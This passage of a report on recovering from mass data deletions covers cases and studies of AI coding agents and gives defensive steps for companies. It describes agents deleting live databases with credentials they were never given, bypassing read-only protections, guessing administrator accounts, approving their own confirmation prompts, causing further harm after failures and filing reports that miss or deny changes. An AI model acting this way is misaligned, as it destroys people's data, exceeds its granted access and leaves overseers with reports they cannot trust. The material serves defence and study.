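The original orders survived in those 215 trials, so a real company might not notice the damage for months. The next accident would then look like an ordinary deletion until someone tried to restore from the backup.

### The argument that these are faults of tools and permissions

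If agents run into only the same hazards as people, the record of human accidents should predict what happens when agents have the same access. Madden argues that agents using Prisma do run into the same hazards, but get into trouble faster. Older versions of Prisma suggested the command that wipes a database whenever the database was in a state they could not handle. Other tools block a dangerous command but include the option for forcing it through in the error message, and an agent trying to make its command succeed uses that option.

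Abdelwahab likewise faults Railway's API and the way it issued tokens. IANS attributes the damage at PocketOS to human design choices: giving the agent excessive access and keeping backups within its reach.

The older cases support this. Atlassian's API let a script delete whole sites, just as Railway's let an agent delete a volume. The same Prisma setting caused problems for a Railway customer and, days later, for an agent. Fast deletion also predates agents, since Atlassian's script would have deleted 200 customers' sites in just over five minutes, before the first support ticket arrived.

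Recovery times look similar too. The agents' deletions at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS took one to three days to repair, well within the range of the human cases. Cyera also cites press reports that one of Amazon's coding agents chose to delete and recreate part of a live system, causing an outage of about 13 hours.

The strongest experimental support comes from *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilt 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests. Most had a matching control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the incident. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs, but in at most 1% of the controls. In the recreated Replit deletion, agents wiped the live database's records in about half of the runs where the project's own tests used that database, and in none of the 15 runs where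 they used a temporary one. Differences between the incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between the models explained 2%.

### The argument that agents are different

Others accept that the tools were dangerous but argue that agents use them in ways that people rarely do. The agent at PocketOS lacked permission to delete the volume, so it searched for a credential that had it. A company that lists only the permissions it gave an agent may underestimate what the agent can delete.

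Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had three models continue 100 real coding sessions each. When the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was in a nearby file, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. That figure may be low because some agents never came across the file. When a file was read-only, the models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 sessions. A written rule against this stopped two of the models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 still did it in 13 sessions.

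In the database tests by Kaya and colleagues, agents with restricted accounts saw an administrator's password in 106 trials and used it in 24, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account did not allow. In another task, agents that were not allowed to delete a table guessed at administrator accounts in 127 of 288 trials, though the databases rejected every attempt.

The damage a mistake could do also seems to have little effect on whether agents act. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine operations tasks and gave them to five combinations of agent and model. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would have stayed contained, and in 64.0% when it would have hit a shared or live system. Vague instructions made their actions much less safe. Of the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully safe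 when the instruction named its target exactly, but only 8.6% were when the instruction could have meant several things.

Companies can also run many agents at once. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a security evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 of them used a shared message board that nobody had assigned to them, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has reported a mass deletion by a group of agents like this. But copies of one model tend to behave alike, so fifty copies given the same badly worded task could make the same mistake in fifty places. When Kaya and colleagues ran each task three times with the same model, either all three runs permanently lost data or none did in at least 94% of cases. Most of that agreement is probably on runs where nothing went wrong, but it is still more than chance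 would produce.

Recovery may depend most on what an agent does after its mistake. Abdelwahab writes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured something similar in a simulated set of apps. In an estimated 25% of cases where an agent's code failed after making some of its changes, the agent then did lasting harm while trying to finish the job, for instance by ordering a product twice or emptying a shopping cart. Agents almost never repaired such harm. Most of the models were old, such as GPT-4o, so newer agents may do better.

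Agents' reports are also unreliable. Kaya and colleagues got no usable report in at least 20% of the trials in which agents caused damage, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. At least 4% of the reports that agents did write missed or denied the change.

### How far the human record carries over

The 2% figure from Wang and colleagues compares models with one another. Nobody has run the same tests on people, so the figure is not evidence that agents behave like people. Models may also differ more than the figure suggests. Kaya and colleagues found that the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, a range about as wide as the one across databases. Their models were small enough to run on a laptop, and none of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

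People also behave in some of the ways that Abdelwahab attributes to agents. The technician in Dallas continued despite the warnings, and the city let police believe for months that their files would be restored. GitLab's engineer stopped the deletion within seconds, but had already spent a long evening trying one fix after another.

The two companies disagree less than they appear to. Railway's article also lists ways agents differ from people, and Madden says agents often ignore warnings. Railway, like Prisma, sells the remedy it recommends.

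Past deletions by scripts and operators are probably a good guide to how long it would take to transfer data and rebuild systems after an agent's mistake. Disks would run at the same speed, and recreating a missing network would take the same work. Checking may take somewhat longer, because the agent could also have changed permissions or accounts. When Kaya and colleagues restored a MySQL database from its recommended backup, an administrator account that the mistake had created was still there.

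Past deletions by scripts and operators are a poor guide to whether any copy would survive a deletion by an agent, because that depends on everything the agent can reach, including credentials that nobody meant to give it. To estimate recovery time for an agent, a company should treat a backup as lost if any password or token on the agent's machine could delete it, and then check whether any copy remains to restore from.

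### Agents that help to restore

Agents might also shorten recovery. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes an assistant called Nissist that suggests fixes to engineers during cloud incidents. In its developers' experiments, it cut the time to contain an incident by about 99% for simple incidents and 95% for hard ones.

*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) reports smaller gains from an agent that restarts failed services. For services that users connect to directly, recovery took 73.4 seconds with the agent and 75.1 with the standard automatic restart. For services that restart quickly, the agent was 2.3 times slower because it spent 13 seconds working out what to do. The agent was up to five times faster when several services failed at once.

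Neither system had to restore deleted data, and 13 seconds hardly matters in a recovery that takes two days. There is also little research on undoing agents' mistakes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on the memory and stored state of AI agents, found that only 27 offered any kind of rollback and that none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it took.

In the example with 200 customers, an agent would help most with the checking. If it cut each person's work from two hours to one by counting records and comparing them with an older copy, the company would save 20 hours. But staff would first have to test the agent on data with known faults, as with Pixar's checking software.

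### Which cases become public

GitLab, Atlassian and Microsoft published detailed reviews after they had their data back. A company that lost everything has less reason to write one and might shut down before it could. The best documented cases therefore probably make recovery look more certain than it is.

User reports are less encouraging. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on the recovery features of AI agent software in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, and undo or rollback led to a full recovery in just 1 of 15 reports. One user undid an agent's bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. Another found that undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. However, 98 of the 128 reports rest entirely on posts in GitHub's issue trackers, which people use when something has broken.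 Many also concern interrupted agent sessions rather than the loss of a company's database.

News coverage favours dramatic losses, and first reports are often inaccurate. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 and found that two, including the deleted Swedish television season, conflicted with their sources. Some lists also mix real harm with researchers' demonstrations, so *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, labels the two separately. Of the 199 incidents Wang and colleagues kept for analysis, 89 were demonstrated attacks and 72 had done real harm, most commonly data loss (32 cases).

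Public cases rarely include companies that quietly restored a backup, or small owners who lost everything and stopped posting about it on forums. Both groups are large, but nobody knows which is larger, so the public cases can't be used to estimate an owner's chance of recovery. The recovery times are safer to use, at least for a company that has an independent copy and can tell which cases its systems resemble.

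## Arranging delete rights and copies before granting access

Much of the work that slowed recovery in these cases would have been easier to do beforehand. The seven steps below start with finding out what an agent could delete, because the later steps depend on that.

### 1. List everything each credential can delete

PocketOS did not know that its token for managing web domains could also delete volumes. Before granting access, staff should look for every password, key and token on the machine where the agent will run, including those in files unrelated to its task. For each one, they should write down the largest thing it can delete and whether the backups would be deleted too.

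According to Railway's *Public API*, choosing "No workspace" for a new token gives it the broadest access, letting it do anything its owner can do in any workspace. Someone in a hurry could easily take "No workspace" to mean less access.

The list should also include automatic deletions, such as those triggered by expiry dates or clean-up jobs. After the UniSuper outage, Google Cloud corrected the system behaviour that scheduled such deletions and manually reviewed all its VMware private clouds to find any others at risk. It had already replaced the internal tool behind the deletion, but that did not change the expiry dates the tool had set earlier.

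A small company can probably make this list in a day or less. The list goes out of date as soon as someone creates another token, so staff have to repeat the search whenever the agent gets a new task or a new machine.

### 2. Take away access the agent does not need

By August 2022, Atlassian had restricted site deletion to systems that needed it for business reasons, such as customer support. It did not publish how many systems lost that permission.

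Railway's narrowest ordinary token covers one environment of one project, but it has no read-only version. In August 2026, dimau asked for one in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*. The accepted answer was that none existed and that the customer should instruct the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PostgreSQL supports database accounts without permission to change anything, so an agent that only needs to read data can use one of those instead.

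Railway also offers AI tools a separate connection. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects to share, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. These limits do not stop an agent from using other tokens it finds. The agent at PocketOS left the route it had been given and used a token from a file, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent on the new connection cannot "go rogue" is too strong. The connection helps only if staff also remove the old tokens from the machine.

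In August 2026, Railway introduced groups that limit each employee to certain projects (*Changelog #0303*, 2026). The feature is in beta for large customers, and administrators keep access to everything. At a small company, an agent may well be running on an administrator's laptop and could therefore have the same access.

An agent does not need the live database for experiments. *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026) describes a Prisma command that creates an empty database and deletes it after 72 hours. However, an empty database cannot show how a change will affect real data. For example, a new rule that every customer must have a phone number will work on an empty database but can fail on the live one if some existing customers have no number.

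Narrow access also fails if it keeps blocking legitimate work, because somebody will eventually give the agent a broader token to finish the job.

### 3. Make deletion soft by every route

In August 2025, eight months before PocketOS lost its database, Railway (2025) announced that volume deletions could be undone, but this applied only to deletions made on its website. Deletions through the API got the 48-hour delay that makes this possible only after the PocketOS deletion, according to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), dated 1 May. An employee also confirmed the change to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* Railway now also delays deletion of a volume's backups.

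*How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* (Abdelwahab) includes simplified code for the website's delay before deletion. The code deleted the volume immediately if a request lacked the delay setting, the user's details or the identifier of the change. Similarly, a blank field at Google gave UniSuper's private cloud an expiry date. A system would be safer if it waited or refused when information was missing.

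Atlassian is not known to have fully kept its 2022 promise to require a soft delete before any customer data is deleted. It blocked bulk site deletions immediately and announced the 14-day delay for sites in November 2022. Atlassian's *Our resilience philosophy* (2023) reports that the delay was in use by September 2023, but that the required soft delete was still only planned. Atlassian does not appear to have announced since then that every system has one. Its *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, updated in July 2026, confirms that customers can restore deleted products for 14 days.

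Google now delays the deletion of private clouds too. According to Google Cloud's *Delete a private cloud*, a deleted private cloud keeps its data and configuration for seven days, and its virtual machines keep running with their connections cut. If this delay had applied when UniSuper's term expired, staff could have cancelled the deletion that morning and avoided most of the rebuilding.

| System | Time to undo a deletion | What skips the delay |
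|---|---|---|
| Atlassian's Jira, Confluence and Opsgenie | 14 days | The "immediate deletion process" |
| Google's VMware private clouds | 7 days | Google's support staff, or someone with approved temporary permission |
| Railway's volumes | 48 hours | Wiping the volume, or deleting data inside it |

The gaps at Railway have already affected customers. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a database volume a week after the API change. According to the reply, a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it. In September, another customer reported in *Volume data loss* that a live app's tables were empty while the volume itself was healthy, so the delay on volume deletion did not help.

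### A delay helps only if someone notices

If a 48-hour deletion delay starts at 6pm on Friday, a business that closes for the weekend could lose its data before anyone returns. Even two weeks may be too short. In *Requesting Recovery of Deleted/Expired Jira & Confluence Site*, bazarai (2025) asked Atlassian to recover a site two weeks after the deactivation email arrived, when the customer had been travelling.

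Cutting off access during the delay helps expose mistakes, because people who use the data soon complain. People may not notice when a rarely opened archive is lost. The loss of Dallas's phone data, for example, went unnoticed for seven months. For data like that, a program should compare the number of items with the previous day's count and alert two people if the number falls sharply.

Staff also need to know how to cancel a deletion. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), a Railway customer tried to recover a development database by reattaching its volume to a service, which did not work. The correct method was to click a link that Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators. Deleting and restoring a test volume would have taught the customer this in a few minutes.

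A delay before permanent deletion can be confusing even when it works. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes repeatedly deleting a volume that seemed to survive every attempt. Railway reported success each time but did not mention that it would keep the volume for 48 hours. An agent that got the same messages might look for a more forceful command, so the response to a delete request should include the date of permanent deletion and how to cancel it.

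### 4. Keep one copy where the agent's credentials do not work

UniSuper kept backups both with Google and outside it. Most companies need only one outside copy, but it has to belong to a separate account whose credentials are not stored anywhere on the agent's machine.

The provider's own backups do not meet this requirement. According to Railway's *Backups*, customers can restore a volume backup only into the same project and environment, so the backup is of little use once the project is deleted. Atlassian now tells customers that it does not use its backups to restore issues, projects or sites that they deleted themselves, although in 2022 it said it regularly did this for individual customers.

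Railway's guide includes a script that exports the database every night and uploads the export to storage elsewhere, and it suggests adding a command that deletes old exports. That command needs a key that can delete files, and an agent with access to the project's settings could find the key. It is better to give the script a key that can only add files and have the storage service delete old exports on a schedule. The service should also keep earlier versions of each file, because a key that can only add files could still overwrite existing ones.

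Storing copies costs little for a small database but a noticeable amount for a large one. Railway charges $0.015 per gigabyte a month, so one full copy of the 10,000 gigabytes in the earlier example of 200 customers would cost $150 a month. Thirty daily copies would cost $4,500 a month and four weekly ones $600, though compression would reduce all of these. The company has to decide whether the saving from weekly copies is worth the risk of losing up to a week's work.

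### 5. Store identifiers, settings and contacts separately

Atlassian's engineers restored sites much faster once they could reuse the old identifiers. They lost days because the deletion had removed customers' contact details. Atlassian reported in August 2022 that it had a way to recover key contacts after a deletion, and reported in November that customers could reach technical support without logging in.

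A soft deletion may not preserve everything. When a customer deletes an Atlassian product, Atlassian keeps the data for the 14-day retention period but deletes the settings immediately, according to its help page. Anyone relying on that period should export the settings first.

A small company may need to save only a file with each customer's identifier, contact details and main settings, and a description of the servers and network, which Terraform files can provide. Staff should keep the saved copy out of the agent's working folder, since Grigorev's agent destroyed the live course platform after unpacking an old state file there.

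The file costs almost nothing to store, but it contains personal data that the company has to protect and keep accurate. The file will probably fail by going out of date, as UniSuper's recovery plan did, so a program should export it every day.

### 6. Delete in small stages and check between them

Atlassian promised to try future deletions on its own sites first, then on gradually larger groups of customers, checking for problems along the way. Each deletion would also need an already tested rollback plan.

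A job covering 883 sites could run on one site, then 10, then 100, then the rest, with a day between stages. It would take three days instead of 23 minutes, but the delay hardly matters when removing an old app. The sites in the early stages must come from the same list as the rest. Atlassian's trial on 30 sites used a different list.

Dallas waited for complaints, but staff have to look for damage directly. At Atlassian, opening one site after the first stage would have been enough to reveal the deletion.

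The system has to enforce pauses between batches itself, because an agent told to work in batches of 10 may run one right after another. Ordinary API rate limits are far too loose for this. Railway allows customers on its Pro plan 50 requests a second, so an agent could ask it to delete 200 volumes in four seconds. A useful limit would count the items deleted, including everything inside a deleted project, and block further deletions after the first few until a person approves more.

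### 7. Rehearse restoring many customers at once

In August 2022 Atlassian planned to simulate a deletion as large as April's before the end of the year. By November, staff had talked through various disasters in a tabletop exercise, but Atlassian had postponed the hands-on restoration of made-up sites to the next quarter. It does not appear to have published the result of that test. The company's current description of its tests mentions tabletop exercises and switching to another data centre or region, which would not restore customers' deleted sites.

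Railway's guide has a simpler exercise for one database. Staff load an export into a spare database, compare its row count with the original's, look at some recent records, and note how long the restore took and how old the export was. These two measurements are better evidence of likely recovery time and data loss than any target.

The exercise puts the spare database on the live server, so it doesn't show how long replacing that server would take. It also ends with a command that deletes the spare database, and a mistake in the name could delete the real one. Staff should run the exercise on a separate server, especially if an agent is doing the work.

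A company with many customers should then delete 20 test customers from a database that others are using and restore them all at once. This takes several people a day or more and requires temporary servers. It can still give false confidence if the test customers are tiny, or if the only engineer who knows the procedure does everything.

### When the law requires permanent erasure

Soft deletion conflicts with the duty to erase some data for good. Atlassian's script had a permanent-deletion mode because the company sometimes has to remove data "for compliance reasons", its chief technology officer told customers in a statement quoted by TechRadar (2022). Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, people can in many circumstances demand that an organisation erase their personal data, and the organisation normally has a month to respond.

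A short delay usually fits within that month. Atlassian gives people 14 days to restore a deleted personal account before erasing it permanently. Backups are harder to fit, because if a company waits 14 days and keeps backups for 30, the last copy disappears on day 44. Whether that is acceptable depends on the applicable law and on how the company restricts the use of its backups, so the company should get legal advice before choosing these periods.

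Restoring a backup can also bring back personal data the company has already erased. Staff need a minimal list of erasure requests, stored outside the backup, so they can repeat the erasures before reopening the service.

Customers who want their data gone sooner can request immediate deletion, according to Atlassian's *Track storage and move data across apps*. *Ability to Self-Serve Expedited Delete of Non-Enterprise Cloud Sites*, an open request on the company's tracker for a way to do this without contacting staff, has only seven votes. Making these customers wait for a person to approve the request seems a small inconvenience compared with the protection it gives everyone else.

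Permanent erasure should therefore be a separate operation with its own permission, rather than a mode of the everyday script. Google's private clouds are a good model. Anyone who wants to end the seven days early has to give a reason and get temporary permission from a designated approver. The agent should have no part in this process.

### Approvals the agent can give itself

A confirmation prompt protects data only if the agent cannot answer it. Since August 2025, Prisma has blocked its database reset command for AI agents it recognises, including Claude Code, Cursor and Replit, unless the user consents (Burk, 2025, *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*). But the agent passes on that consent by setting a variable, and nothing prevents it from doing so without asking the user.

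Sundarani acknowledges this weakness and recommends a written rule that the agent must never approve its own request. Such rules help, but one model that Lim and Neo tested sometimes ignored them. Prisma's check also misses agents it does not recognise, and it cannot stop an agent from deleting tables through another program.

Prisma 8, now the default for new users, has no reset command. When a change to the database's structure would destroy data, Prisma lists each table or column the change would delete, and approval covers only that list. Madden admits that no tool can stop an agent that has the database password from connecting directly. Existing projects may stay on version 7 for a while because version 8 still lacks some of version 7's features.

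Approval should come from a different person, using an account and a device that the agent cannot control. Railway's website, for example, requires an administrator for destructive changes, and a second proof of identity if the customer has turned that on. The approver also needs to see what will be deleted. A prompt reading "Delete 883 customer sites" would have stopped Atlassian's engineers, whereas the Dallas technician typed the required phrase because he thought he was removing old copies.

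Asking for approval too often makes people careless, so prompts are best kept for permanent deletions and unusually large ones.

### A test of readiness

A company can find out in a day or two whether a system is ready for an agent by testing it on the agent's real machine, with test data and exact copies of the agent's permissions.

1. **Search the machine.** Can staff name the largest thing that each credential they find can delete?
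2. **Delete a test customer by every route.** Can they undo each deletion without asking the provider for a favour?
3. **Try to delete a test file stored beside the independent copy.** Does every credential on the machine fail?
4. **Lock the main account and restore 20 test customers from that copy.** Is the service usable again within the time that real customers would accept, with the checking included?
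5. **Start a deletion late on a Friday without warning the team.** Does someone notice and cancel it before the delay runs out?

If the third answer is no, the agent should not have access to live data, because one mistake could delete both the original and the last copy. If any other answer is no, the agent can work on a throwaway database or with a read-only account until staff have fixed the problem and repeated the test.
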